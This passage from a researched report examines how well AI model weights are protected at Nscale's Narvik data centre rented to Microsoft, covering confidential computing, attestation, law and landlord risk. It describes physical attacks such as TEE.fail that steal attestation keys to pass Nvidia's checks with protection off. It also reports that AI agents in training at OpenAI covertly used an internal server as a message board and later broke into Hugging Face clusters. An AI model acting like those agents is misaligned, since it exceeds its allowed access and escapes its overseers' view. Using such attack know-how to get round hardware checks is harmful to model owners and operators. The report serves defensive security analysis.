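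As with the firmware checks, the system keeps Nscale out only if Microsoft or the model owner runs the key service and controls the list of acceptable fingerprints, on machines Nscale does not administer. Otherwise an Nscale administrator could add a rule that releases the key to an ordinary server.

Microsoft could buy the key service from a specialist. In October 2025, SiliconANGLE described one from the security company Fortanix that releases keys only after checking both the main processor and the AI chips. Nvidia also runs a checking service, but Microsoft might prefer to check the reports itself because Nvidia is an investor in Nscale.

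If OpenAI wanted to keep its weights from Microsoft as well, it would have to run the key service itself and approve the program that loads the weights. Attestation shows which program is running, but that program may still leak the weights. A version with a hidden copying function would pass the check if its fingerprint were on the approved list. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, faces a similar problem with Model Vault, which is supposed to hide customers' data from both the cloud provider and Cohere. Kerner reported that Cohere plans to publish the software that serves its models so that outside auditors can look for leaks. OpenAI would probably not want to publish its own serving software, but it could let a few auditors read it.

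### What the racks at Narvik support

Narvik may end up with both the GB300 racks from the 2025 plan and the Rubin chips that Microsoft added in April 2026. The two generations differ a good deal in what they can protect.

| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Main processors | 36 Grace | 36 Vera |
| Nvidia's confidential computing | Since October 2026 | Part of the design |
| Protection for the main processor | Unclear; Grace lacks Arm's system for isolating virtual machines | Yes |
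| Encrypted links between all 72 AI chips | Unclear | Yes |

In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, required an Intel or AMD main processor with built-in protection for virtual machines. The Grace processor in a GB300 rack instead uses a design from the British company Arm. It lacks Arm's equivalent protection because Nvidia settled Grace's design before Arm had finished its standard, according to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. When Microsoft ordered GB300 chips for Loughton and Narvik in the autumn of 2025, the racks therefore did not meet Nvidia's published requirements for confidential computing.

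A reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, suggests otherwise. It says the lack of support is specific to the GB10, a small Grace Blackwell chip for desktop machines, which implies that the larger systems had the feature. But the white paper deserves more weight than a one-line reply.

This changed in October 2026, when Nvidia launched a version of its confidential computing called Confidential Bare Metal and extended its protection to Grace Blackwell racks, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google is adding support on its own GB300 systems. The new version is for developers of advanced models who rent whole servers from other companies. Nvidia says that the model owner operates and verifies the machines, which keeps the company that supplies them "outside the trusted boundary". Microsoft probably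 has a similar rental arrangement at Narvik.

How this works with Grace is less clear, though bare metal probably removes the main difficulty. Grace lacks the Arm feature that isolates a customer's virtual machine from the landlord's software underneath it. On a bare-metal server, the tenant's operating system runs directly on the processor, so there is no such software. Attestation can then cover the firmware, which the landlord installs.

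It is still unclear whether the GB300 encrypts Grace's memory, through which the weights normally pass on their way to the AI chips. It is also unclear whether it encrypts the links among all 72 AI chips, since the August 2025 paper described encrypted links among no more than eight. If it doesn't encrypt all those links, a model owner could try to keep each copy of the weights on a few chips, but those chips would still exchange data through the rack's switches.

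Nvidia has been much clearer about the Vera Rubin rack, which it treats as one protected area containing the 72 AI chips, the 36 Vera processors and the connections between them. WWT, a technology reseller, calls this the first protected environment to cover a whole rack, which suggests that the GB300 lacks one. The difference matters at Narvik because Nscale probably administers the switches. On a Vera Rubin rack, its network staff should see only encrypted traffic between the chips.

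The 30,000 Rubin chips will probably come in these racks, because Nscale said in April that the order built on an earlier Vera Rubin rollout for Microsoft. Nscale switched on its first Vera Rubin racks, which use Dell servers, in November 2026 at a site it did not identify, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale marks launch of first servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system*. Sina lists Dell among the manufacturers that offer Nvidia's protection in certified systems, so the hardware at Narvik will probably have it. If Microsoft did swap some of its GB300 order for Rubin chips, it gained better protection, though there is no sign that it swapped them for that reason.

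Microsoft would also need compatible software. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* covers confidential containers, a version for companies that run applications under Kubernetes. It lists only Intel and AMD processors, and does not include the GB300 or Vera Rubin. Microsoft may therefore have to use the bare-metal version at Narvik or wait for Nvidia to extend the list.

### How much computing it costs

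Nvidia has published measurements for the HGX B300, a server with eight AI chips of the same generation as the GB300 but with Intel main processors. The company ran Qwen 3.5, a Chinese model with 397 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, in a virtual machine with the protection on and then off. The tests ranged from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Prompts were 1,024 or 8,192 tokens, and each answer was 1,024 tokens.

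| Prompt length | Smallest loss of output | Largest loss | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Only two of the 14 tests lost 2% or less, though the losses are still small. Much of the loss comes from encrypting each instruction that the main processor sends to the AI chips, so a server loses less when each instruction sets off more work.

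These figures may not apply to Narvik. Nvidia tested its own product, using serving software modified to reduce the loss. Microsoft and OpenAI would have to make similar changes to the software they use. A model spread across a whole rack would also send much more traffic over encrypted links than one on eight chips. Nvidia says that Vera Rubin performs almost as well with the protection on, but gives no measurements. Loading a model would probably also take longer, because encryption slows transfers from the main processor to the AI chips.

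Even so, the cost looks modest beside the value of the weights. The average loss across all 14 tests was 3.9%. On Microsoft's original Narvik agreement, a loss of that size would be worth about $48 million a year, or $240 million over five years. If the model is worth $10 billion, as in the earlier example, the protection would pay for itself by lowering the chance of theft over those five years by 2.4 percentage points. However, Microsoft would lose the computing capacity and OpenAI would get most of the benefit, so they would have to agree on who pays.

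### Does Microsoft use it?

Microsoft has sold confidential computing for years. In 2024 it began renting out virtual machines with a protected Nvidia H100 chip, and it previewed a protected service based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. Whisper's weights are public, so that service was meant to protect customers' recordings.

It is much less clear whether Microsoft serves its largest secret models this way. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* and Sina list Azure and Nscale among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. But a provider can offer the feature to customers who ask for it without using it for every model it serves.

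The best recent evidence suggests that the work of extending confidential computing to whole racks is unfinished. On 19 November 2026, Salvator (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* that the companies were "collaborating to extend" it to bare-metal and rack-scale systems, and that the work "will help" protect models during processing. Although Vera Rubin racks were already running in Azure data centres by then, Microsoft was probably not yet routinely protecting whole racks, even in its own buildings.

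That announcement doesn't mention rented sites. Its reference to bare metal could describe Narvik, but it could equally describe the bare servers that Azure provides to OpenAI. Nscale's April announcement about the Rubin chips doesn't mention encryption. Narvik is not due to open until 2027, so Microsoft and Nvidia may finish the protection in time, and Microsoft could require it before loading secret weights there.

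Other companies already rely on this kind of protection on premises they don't control. Apple is extending Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from its devices, to Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and uses confidential computing there, according to Nvidia. Apple's main concern is its users' data, so a closer comparison is a project by Dell and SpaceXAI, which use the technology to protect secret weights on machines at customers' own sites. There, as at Narvik, the people who can open the servers don't work for the model's owner.

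### Attacks on protected processors

Researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing in the autumn of 2025. All three involve placing a device between a server's main processor and its memory, so the attacker must be able to open the machine.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and colleagues in Britain, used a device that cost about $50 to attack Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The researchers could read protected data on the Intel machines and bypass attestation on the AMD machines. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University in the United States, also attacked Intel processors with DDR4. Nvidia's newest servers do not use DDR4, so these two results mattered mainly as a warning.

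The WireTap team then extended its work to DDR5, the memory in most current servers, with a new attack called TEE.fail that used equipment costing less than $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the attestation keys of fully updated machines. The attack also worked on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, which have an added defence against earlier attacks of this kind.

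Losing an attestation key is much worse than losing one server's data because an attacker can use the key to sign false reports. The researchers used stolen keys to run AI work on Nvidia chips with the protection off while still passing Nvidia's checks. A key service could therefore send the key that decrypts a model's weights to a machine that leaves them readable. TEE.fail defeats Nvidia's protections only indirectly, since the researchers did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip, although Wombatech (2025) described it as defeating the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

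Intel (2025) accepted that the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6, but said that its protection is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position and planned no fix. Nvidia's position was less clear. Two months before TEE.fail, a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed devices on the memory connection among the "basic physical attacks" that Nvidia aimed to stop, while excluding "sophisticated physical attacks". TEE.fail is cheap enough to seem basic, but the white paper leaves the protection of main memory to Intel and AMD.

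The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a cloud company that runs its own buildings and whose customers mostly worry about other customers and remote administrators. But at Narvik the landlord's technicians open the servers as part of their job. The equipment for the TEE.fail attack would fit the budget of RAND's lowest class of attacker, though few amateurs would have the skill or the access. A state agency that recruited a technician could supply the skill.

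### Would the attacks work at Narvik?

None of these results shows that an attack would work on the racks planned for Narvik. The researchers tested Intel and AMD processors, while the GB300 and Vera Rubin racks use Nvidia's own processors with a different type of memory. The AI chips' memory is also inside the chip package, where it would be far harder to attach a device. If the Rubin chips came instead in Nvidia's eight-chip servers, which use Intel or AMD processors, TEE.fail would be much more relevant.

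The lack of a published attack on Grace or Vera is only mildly reassuring. Vera is new and expensive, so researchers have had little chance to examine it. If the GB300 rack leaves Grace's memory unencrypted, an attacker who reached that memory would have no encryption to break. Vera may resist this kind of attack better, but that depends on details of its memory encryption that outsiders have yet to test.

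Microsoft could limit the damage from a stolen attestation key by recording the identity of every chip when it accepts the machines, and releasing decryption keys only to chips on that list. An attestation key stolen from a server in another country would then be useless at Narvik. The list wouldn't help if the thief had attacked one of Narvik's own trays. Microsoft would therefore also need to withhold decryption keys from any tray that had been offline without explanation or had come back from repair, until someone it trusted had inspected it. At the repair rate assumed earlier, that person would inspect a tray almost every day.

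## What do British and Norwegian law require of each company?

Britain and Norway both regulate companies that run important computer systems, and Nscale and Microsoft must follow those rules whatever the terms of their contract. Norway's rules for data centres have applied since January 2025, while Britain's are still going through Parliament.

### The British Bill

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, as Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) note in *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs. This gave them the same standing as water and energy systems but no new security duties. In a policy paper also called *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, the government acknowledged that data centres still faced no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

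The government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) to fill that gap. It would amend 2018 regulations that already cover cloud services. The Commons passed the Bill in June 2026 and considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After the Bill becomes law, its data centre rules will start only when ministers make further regulations, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. A site that opens in 2027 might run for some time before they apply.

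The rules would cover any data centre with at least 1 megawatt of power available for its computers, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the building only for its own computing. Loughton's planned 50 megawatts exceeds both thresholds. The regulator would be Ofcom, which also oversees telecoms and broadcasting. The original text paired Ofcom with the technology secretary, but the government's later papers name Ofcom alone.

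An operator would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the systems its service relies on. After learning of a significant incident, it would have 24 hours to send Ofcom a first notice and 72 hours to send a full one, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Ofcom could enter the premises, examine equipment and interview staff. The main text of CoreWeave's contracts doesn't give customers these rights, so Ofcom might be able to inspect more of a site like Loughton than the tenant can.

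### Who would have owed what at Loughton

| | Nscale | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Role in law | Data centre operator | Cloud provider |
| Regulator | Ofcom | Information Commission |
| When duties apply | After the Bill passes and further regulations follow | Already, with additions from the Bill |
| What it must secure | Systems the data centre relies on | Systems Azure relies on |
| Incidents to report under the Bill | Those that had, or could have had, a significant impact | Those that had, or are likely to have, a significant impact |
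| Whom to warn afterwards | Customers in Britain likely to suffer harm | The same |

Microsoft has left Loughton, so its column shows only the duties it would have had there. Nscale's duties don't depend on who its tenant is. Microsoft would still have had its own duty as a tenant, because a cloud provider must manage risks to the systems it relies on, whether or not it owns them.

Nscale's legal position depends partly on what it rents out. The Bill has a separate category for companies that provide "ongoing management of information technology systems" and have access to systems their customer relies on. Nscale would probably fall into this category if it ran Microsoft's operating software. If it rented out bare metal, it would still maintain the servers through their management controllers, which might be enough to include it. If Nscale were included, the Information Commission would regulate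 this work and Ofcom would regulate the building.

The difference in reporting rules matters if an attempted theft fails. If a guard at Loughton caught a technician leaving with a drive full of model weights, Nscale might have to report the incident because it could have had a significant impact. Microsoft could argue that it didn't have to report the incident because Azure had not been affected and was unlikely to be.

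The duty to warn customers would give a model owner little protection. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), the duty begins only after the operator has sent its full notice to the regulator, which may be three days after the operator learned of the incident. It also covers only customers in the United Kingdom. Nscale would warn Microsoft, but OpenAI, an American company, might have no right to a warning from either. A notification deadline in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would probably protect it better.

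The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though some breaches would have a lower maximum of £10 million or 2%. Nscale's maximum would be £17 million, based on its revenue in the first half of 2026. This would rise as the company grew, since 4% of a year's payments under the original Narvik agreement is about $50 million. Microsoft's maximum would be about $11 billion, based on revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year. Any fine would go to the government, not to OpenAI.

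The existing regulations have produced few reports. The same department counted 13 incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021 across all the sectors the regulations cover. Regulators also complained that they had read about serious incidents in the press without receiving the details the law required. The Bill's broader definition of an incident should help, but a company still has to notice a theft and decide that it was significant.

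### Norway's three Acts

Norway's Electronic Communications Act, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to the data centre itself. Companies that operate data centres above 0.5 megawatts must register with Nkom, the communications authority, which supervises them. They must keep their services adequately secure, prepare for emergencies and report serious incidents. Nscale is the obvious operator at Narvik. It can pay Nordscale to run the power and cooling, but it would presumably still be answerable to Nkom for meeting these requirements. It is unclear whether Nscale has registered the campus yet.

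Norway's Digital Security Act, in force since October 2025, applies more directly to Microsoft's part of the work. It requires cloud services to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The Act follows the European Union's first directive on network security, under which a cloud company answers mainly to the country where it has its European head office. Microsoft's is in Ireland, so Norwegian officials may have more say over Nscale's building than over the Azure services inside it.

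The Security Act is much stricter, but it applies to a private company only if a ministry decides that the company matters to a fundamental national function, such as defence or the power supply. No such decision about Narvik is publicly known. A ministry seems unlikely to make one while the site mainly serves commercial customers, though the government might reconsider if Norwegian public services came to depend on it. If the Act did apply, the authorities could require security clearance for people who enter sensitive areas. The state would then check Nscale's technicians itself, using information that an employer cannot see.

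### Do these laws protect the weights?

British and Norwegian law protect model weights only as one kind of data on a regulated system. Britain's *Summary of the Bill* counts the digital data that systems "use or share" as part of those systems, which includes weights. But it explains that the regulations are meant to keep services running, and copying a model does not interrupt the service. Current British rules require companies to report only incidents that significantly disrupt a service, so Microsoft might not have to tell the regulator about a theft of weights from Azure that caused no such disruption.

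The Bill would improve this by covering attacks that break into a system without disrupting it. An operator deciding which customers to warn would also have to consider whether someone had compromised the confidentiality of their data. However, a theft would still have to be significant for Britain before the operator had to report it. If a criminal group stole an OpenAI model in Essex, OpenAI, in California, would bear most of the immediate loss. Nscale would have a clearer duty to report if the group was likely to use the model against British targets.

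Ministers could make stricter rules later without another Act. In its memorandum *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the department told a parliamentary committee that future regulations could deal with unauthorised access, loss of confidentiality and the physical environment around the machines. Such regulations could cover drive destruction or limits on outgoing traffic, but the government has not proposed either.

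The EU's AI Act comes closer to protecting the weights themselves. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. If OpenAI sold such a model to EU customers and ran it at Narvik, this duty would cover Nscale's data centre there. But the duty would fall on OpenAI, which would have to pass it on to Nscale through Microsoft.

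If the weights were stolen, trade secret law in Britain and Norway could let OpenAI sue the thief, and perhaps anyone who knowingly received the weights, even without a contract. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the weights secret, so a defendant could argue that security at the rented site was too weak.

### What a government could demand

Police in both countries can search premises and seize machines under ordinary criminal law. In Britain, they can also use a notice under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 to require someone to hand over a key or the decrypted data. Norway's Criminal Procedure Act lets police order anyone who deals with a computer system to provide what the police need to get into it.

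What they would obtain depends on which company they approach. The table applies if Microsoft rents bare metal at Narvik and keeps the encryption keys on its own systems.

| What the government wants | From Nscale | From Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Door records and camera footage | Yes | Only copies it receives |
| Servers and drives | Yes | No, because Nscale has them |
| Readable weights | Probably not | Yes, unless the model owner keeps the key |
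| Customers' stored questions and files | Only in encrypted form | Yes, where it can decrypt them |
| An end to the service | Yes, by cutting the power | Yes, by closing accounts or withholding keys |

Nscale could still give an agency valuable help. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the intelligence services obtain warrants to hack equipment, and Nscale, if it cooperated, could let their specialists into the data hall or give them access to the management controllers. This would be a lawful version of the insider attack that model owners worry about. A key service that withheld keys from altered machines would hinder the agency as much as it would hinder a thief.

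Governments therefore have good reason to approach the company that controls the encryption. The 2016 Act lets ministers order communications companies, which can include cloud services, to maintain the technical ability to provide data. Early in 2025 Britain reportedly used this power to demand access to Apple customers' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. A similar order to Microsoft would be less useful if only OpenAI held the key to its model weights.

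The new Bill would also let ministers direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security, and compliance would take priority over the companies' other duties under the regulations. The Bill provides for secrecy, so Nscale might be unable to tell Microsoft about a direction concerning Microsoft's machines. In August 2026 the government proposed further changes in the House of Lords, including "vendor-related directions", apparently to deal with suppliers it considers a risk.

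Norway's Security Act already gives the cabinet a broad emergency power to block activity that threatens national security, even if the company involved is not otherwise subject to the Act. The cabinet used this power in 2021 to stop a Russian-controlled company from buying the Norwegian engine maker Bergen Engines. It could in principle use the same power to halt a sale of the Narvik site or restrict what happens there.

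### Does a European landlord keep American authorities out?

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 arose from a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors sought the emails with a warrant, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not cover them. The Act requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. Investigators still need a warrant or another suitable legal order.

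Under that test, Nscale's ownership of the machines makes little difference, because Microsoft would control the accounts at Narvik and could retrieve a customer's stored files over the network without asking Nscale. If the customer had encrypted the files with a key that Microsoft never received, Microsoft could hand over only the encrypted files, regardless of Nscale's nationality.

Microsoft can challenge an order in court, especially if it conflicts with another country's law. Norway applies the EU's data protection rules, which restrict transfers of personal data in response to foreign orders. But Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he said this had not happened. Microsoft seems equally unable to give that guarantee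 for data in Norway.

A US court might well claim jurisdiction over Nscale too, because of its American projects and planned share sale, but Nscale would have less to hand over than Microsoft.

The CLOUD Act matters little for the weights of American models, because OpenAI and Microsoft presumably keep copies in the United States, where US authorities could demand them without seeking the copies in Narvik. European customers have more reason to worry about the Act, because their questions and files may exist only on the rented machines.

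### The argument over "sovereign" capacity

Nscale and several governments promote local data centres as "sovereign" capacity, meaning computing that a country can rely on without depending on a foreign power. Telecompaper's *UK govt announces new Data Centre Covenant* reports that the British government promised in the 2026 Budget to support the capacity needed for technological sovereignty. Clark and colleagues explain that the voluntary covenant lets data centres that the government considers "exceptionally strategic" generate their own power while they wait for a grid connection. This would be very useful at Loughton if Nscale qualified.

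Supporters of local data centres can argue that hosting them gives a country more power over them. Ofcom could send inspectors to Loughton, and Norway could stop a hostile buyer at Narvik, but neither could do this at a data centre in Texas. Local sites also offer some protection if a foreign government restricts exports of new chips, because the chips already installed would still be there.

Critics reply that foreign companies control most of what makes the Narvik site useful. Microsoft would hold the accounts, an American developer would probably own the most valuable weights, and Nvidia would supply the chips and their updates. American sanctions could oblige Microsoft to cut off a customer while Nscale's machines kept running. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, September 2026) reported the argument that emergency powers over AI are not enough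 if British firms still rely on foreign technology. In June, MPs had voted 255 to 77 against requiring the government to publish a strategy on that reliance, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

Strong security for the model weights also weakens the case for sovereignty. If Norway took over the Narvik halls in a crisis, Microsoft or OpenAI could withhold the keys, leaving the government with thousands of chips but no access to the secret models that had run on them. The government could run an open-weight model instead if its engineers could operate the cluster without Microsoft. This would give Norway some independence, though probably with a less capable model than its businesses had been using.

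Britain is also seeking powers over AI developers. In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to help it investigate AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what seems to be the same amendment as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI regulation, including the lack of a legal right of access to models. If the amendment becomes law, Britain could claim a right to examine an OpenAI model served from Narvik, even though the data centre is in Norway. That right would be easier to enforce because OpenAI has staff and customers in Britain.

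## Does a landlord add risk compared with Microsoft's own data centres?

If Microsoft did not rent at Narvik, it would probably serve the same models from its own data centres. Renting is likely to be somewhat riskier, because it brings a second company's staff and systems close to the models' weights. How much riskier depends mainly on whether a mistake by Nscale alone could expose the weights.

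### Why a landlord might add risk

At Narvik, Nscale's technicians would do the work that Microsoft's technicians do elsewhere, but Microsoft's administrators would keep their remote access. An attacker can also target the managers, suppliers and office computers of each extra company.

With Nscale as landlord, each company would see only some of the warning signs. Suppose a technician enters a hall at three in the morning and a server there restarts ten minutes later. Nscale would see an authorised employee at work, and Microsoft would see what looks like an ordinary hardware fault. In Microsoft's own building, one security team could compare the door record with the restart and ask why nobody had opened a repair ticket.

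Nscale is also new to running data centres. In September 2026 it had five sites in operation, four of them colocation sites shared with other organisations (Deutscher, 2026, *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*). Together they have 25,000 active chips, fewer than the 30,000 Rubin chips planned for Narvik alone. Nscale bought some experience in December 2025 when it acquired Future-tech, a British engineering firm with about 60 specialists in designing and managing data centres (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI cloud startup Nscale raises $2B in funding at $14.6B valuation*). But it is growing very fast, and the value of its active contracts rose from $0.5 billion at the end of 2025 to about $6.4 billion in mid-November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*).

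### Why it might not

Microsoft relies on contractors too, and it has not always supervised them well. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain US Defense Department systems. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to tell whether they were safe. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for that work.

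Microsoft's best-known breaches also did not involve landlords. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen signing key to forge the digital passes that open Microsoft email accounts, and read mail at 22 organisations, including US government departments. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a coding flaw let it open business ones. Microsoft never established how the hackers got it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Later that year, Russian hackers guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login check, and used the account's permissions to read senior executives' email.

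Neither group had to enter a data centre. Similar mistakes could expose model weights at Narvik, because keeping the weights from Nscale depends on accounts and a key service controlled by Microsoft or the model owner.

Microsoft can also make a landlord follow its rules. At Glomfjord, where the guards work for the security company Securitas, Nscale's job advertisement for a *Datacenter Security Manager (Glomfjord)* lists duties that include supporting customers' security audits and meeting their physical security standards. If Nscale does this at Glomfjord, Microsoft could presumably get the same at Narvik. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that large AI developers go further, renting bare metal and generally letting the neocloud's operators read information from their systems but not change anything.

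With enough separation between the two companies, a landlord could make theft harder. Suppose that Microsoft and Nscale each had a hypothetical 2% chance of letting a thief in over five years, and that the two failures were unrelated. If either failure exposed the weights, the total chance would be just under 4%. If the thief needed both failures, it would be 0.04%, compared with 2% for Microsoft alone. Real failures are often related, since both companies may use the same faulty firmware or face the same state agency. At Narvik, the answer probably differs by type of attack. An Nscale administrator working remotely would need a key that Microsoft can withhold, but a skilled technician with an open server might not need anything from Microsoft.

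| Weak point | Microsoft's own hall | Narvik | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People near the racks | Microsoft's staff and contractors | Staff and contractors of Nscale and Nordscale | Microsoft supplies the second person for repairs |
| Door and repair records | Microsoft holds them | Nscale holds them | Live copies for Microsoft |
| Controllers and firmware | Microsoft runs them | Nscale probably runs them | Withholding keys from altered machines |
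| Security parts in servers | Microsoft's own designs in new servers | Probably standard parts | A special order before delivery |
| Microsoft's accounts and keys | Exposed to Microsoft's mistakes | The same | Better security at Microsoft |
| Insolvency of the operator | Very unlikely | A real possibility | An agreement with the lenders |

### What is known about Nscale's security

Most public information about Nscale's security certificates comes from its job advertisements. One from late 2025, *Senior Information Security Manager*, was for a role helping to build and manage the company's security framework. It listed several certification programmes, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, but did not make clear which certificates Nscale already held.

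ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate covers only the activities and places within its scope. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's tests of whether safeguards worked over a period, usually three months to a year. Nscale does not seem to have published a list of the sites that any certificate covers. Narvik's halls are not finished, so they can't yet have the operating history that a SOC 2 Type II report requires. Microsoft will have to inspect the site itself, or keep secret model weights elsewhere until an auditor has several months of operation to examine.

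Independent tests don't fill the gap. SemiAnalysis reviewed 84 providers for ClusterMAX 2.0, with security as one of ten categories, but could not get access to Nscale's chips. Its later security tests covered 25 providers but left most of them unnamed, so the results are not evidence for or against Nscale.

The risks that press accounts cite from Nscale's prospectus mostly concern money and construction. The prospectus may well warn of cyberattacks too, but companies selling shares almost always include such a warning, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It would therefore be weak evidence of whether Nscale is more or less careful than its rivals.

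No break-in or data theft at an Nscale site has become public. The transformer fire and cooling leaks at Glomfjord were equipment failures, not security breaches. This record is only mildly reassuring, because Nscale has not been running large numbers of machines for long, and customers may forbid a landlord to discuss incidents, as Meta does in its contract with CoreWeave.

### Security failures at other neoclouds

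Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. They worked from a customer's position and used only flaws that were already public. On some clusters they could see information about other customers, including banks, AI developers and a national intelligence agency. On one, they used two accounts of their own to show that a customer could run code on another customer's machines.

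| What they found | Cause | Relevance to Narvik |
|---|---|---|
| A customer could list 532 machines and connections on the network between racks | The provider set up a private partition but left the default one open | Small if Microsoft has the network to itself |
| A customer's dashboard contained a key to every customer's records | The provider limited what the screen showed, not what the key could read | Depends on whether Nscale monitors several customers with one system |
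| A customer could run code on another's machines | Shared control software, weak network rules and programs more than two years out of date | Small on bare metal that only Microsoft uses |
| One key gave the provider full control of every server in a cluster | The provider installed it for its own use | Serious under a managed service |

Most of these flaws let one customer reach another, so they would matter less at Narvik if Microsoft has whole halls to itself. The dashboard may be an exception, because if Nscale monitors Narvik and Glomfjord with the same system, a key with poorly restricted access could show ByteDance's staff how busy Microsoft's machines are. That wouldn't expose the weights, but it could help someone plan a theft.

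The causes are more worrying than the flaws themselves, because they are ordinary and Nscale could easily share them. One provider said it had left out a network security key in its rush to hand over the machines, and Nscale also faces penalties for missing delivery deadlines. Only a handful of the providers had an automated way to follow security notices, and most of the rest installed fixes once a month or less often. SemiAnalysis does not say how many providers failed each test, so its findings are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens.

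Azure did better, passing several of the checks, but its Nvidia driver was older than the minimum safe version. Microsoft also pays outsiders who report flaws in Azure, with top rewards above $100,000. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that paid such rewards.

A model's developer can miss an intruder too. According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was training began using one of the company's internal servers as a message board on 12 May 2026, and OpenAI did not discover this until 4 July. Agents from OpenAI later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator rights over several clusters on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the attack two days later. An intruder could copy out the half-terabyte model in the earlier example in 11 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second.

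### Who stands behind Nscale

Nscale's ownership has changed since it signed the Narvik agreement. SiliconANGLE reported that Nscale absorbed the joint venture in March 2026, and Aker then became Nscale's largest owner, according to Datacenter Forum. Microsoft now deals with one company at the site. Aker has a strong interest in Narvik's success, but as a shareholder it would not normally have to pay Nscale's debts or damages unless it had given a guarantee, and it has not announced one.

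In May 2026 a reorganisation placed a new parent, Nscale Limited, above the group's older companies, as Rijo described. This should not affect security at Narvik as long as the company bound by Microsoft's contract still controls the site and its staff.

Nscale's debt may matter more. It rose from $137.4 million at the end of June 2026 to $5.5 billion at the end of September, according to Dina. The company lost $1.69 billion in the first nine months of the year. A landlord short of money might cut costs in ways that don't delay delivery, such as by doing without a second technician on the night shift.

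Nvidia has become one of Nscale's main sources of money. It committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion that Nscale agreed to raise in September through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The non-voting shares Nvidia is due to hold after the listing won't let it choose directors or block a sale of the company, but it could still put pressure on Nscale as its lender and chip supplier. Nvidia has no duty to give Nscale priority when chips are scarce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and venture investors expect the company to make fewer deals, so Nscale could have to look for money elsewhere.

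Nscale has also delayed its share listing. On 10 November, Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026) relayed the newspaper's story, which Reuters could not verify. By 4 December, Nscale had postponed the listing until 2027, probably March, according to *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The article attributed the delay to unsettled investors and obstacles to building in Britain and Norway.

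A listing would have one security benefit, because US rules generally require listed companies to describe how they manage cyber risks and to disclose any incident that matters to investors. Domestic companies must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is serious enough. Outsiders may now have to wait longer for that information about Nscale.

### What lenders could seize

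Two loans could affect Narvik. Funds managed by the investment firms PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx led the $1.4 billion loan secured on AI chips, which Nscale said would pay for clusters in Norway and three other countries. Four commercial banks and Eksfin, the Norwegian state's export finance agency, are providing the $790 million Narvik financing, according to Nscale (2026). Nscale has not said what these lenders could take if it failed to repay them.

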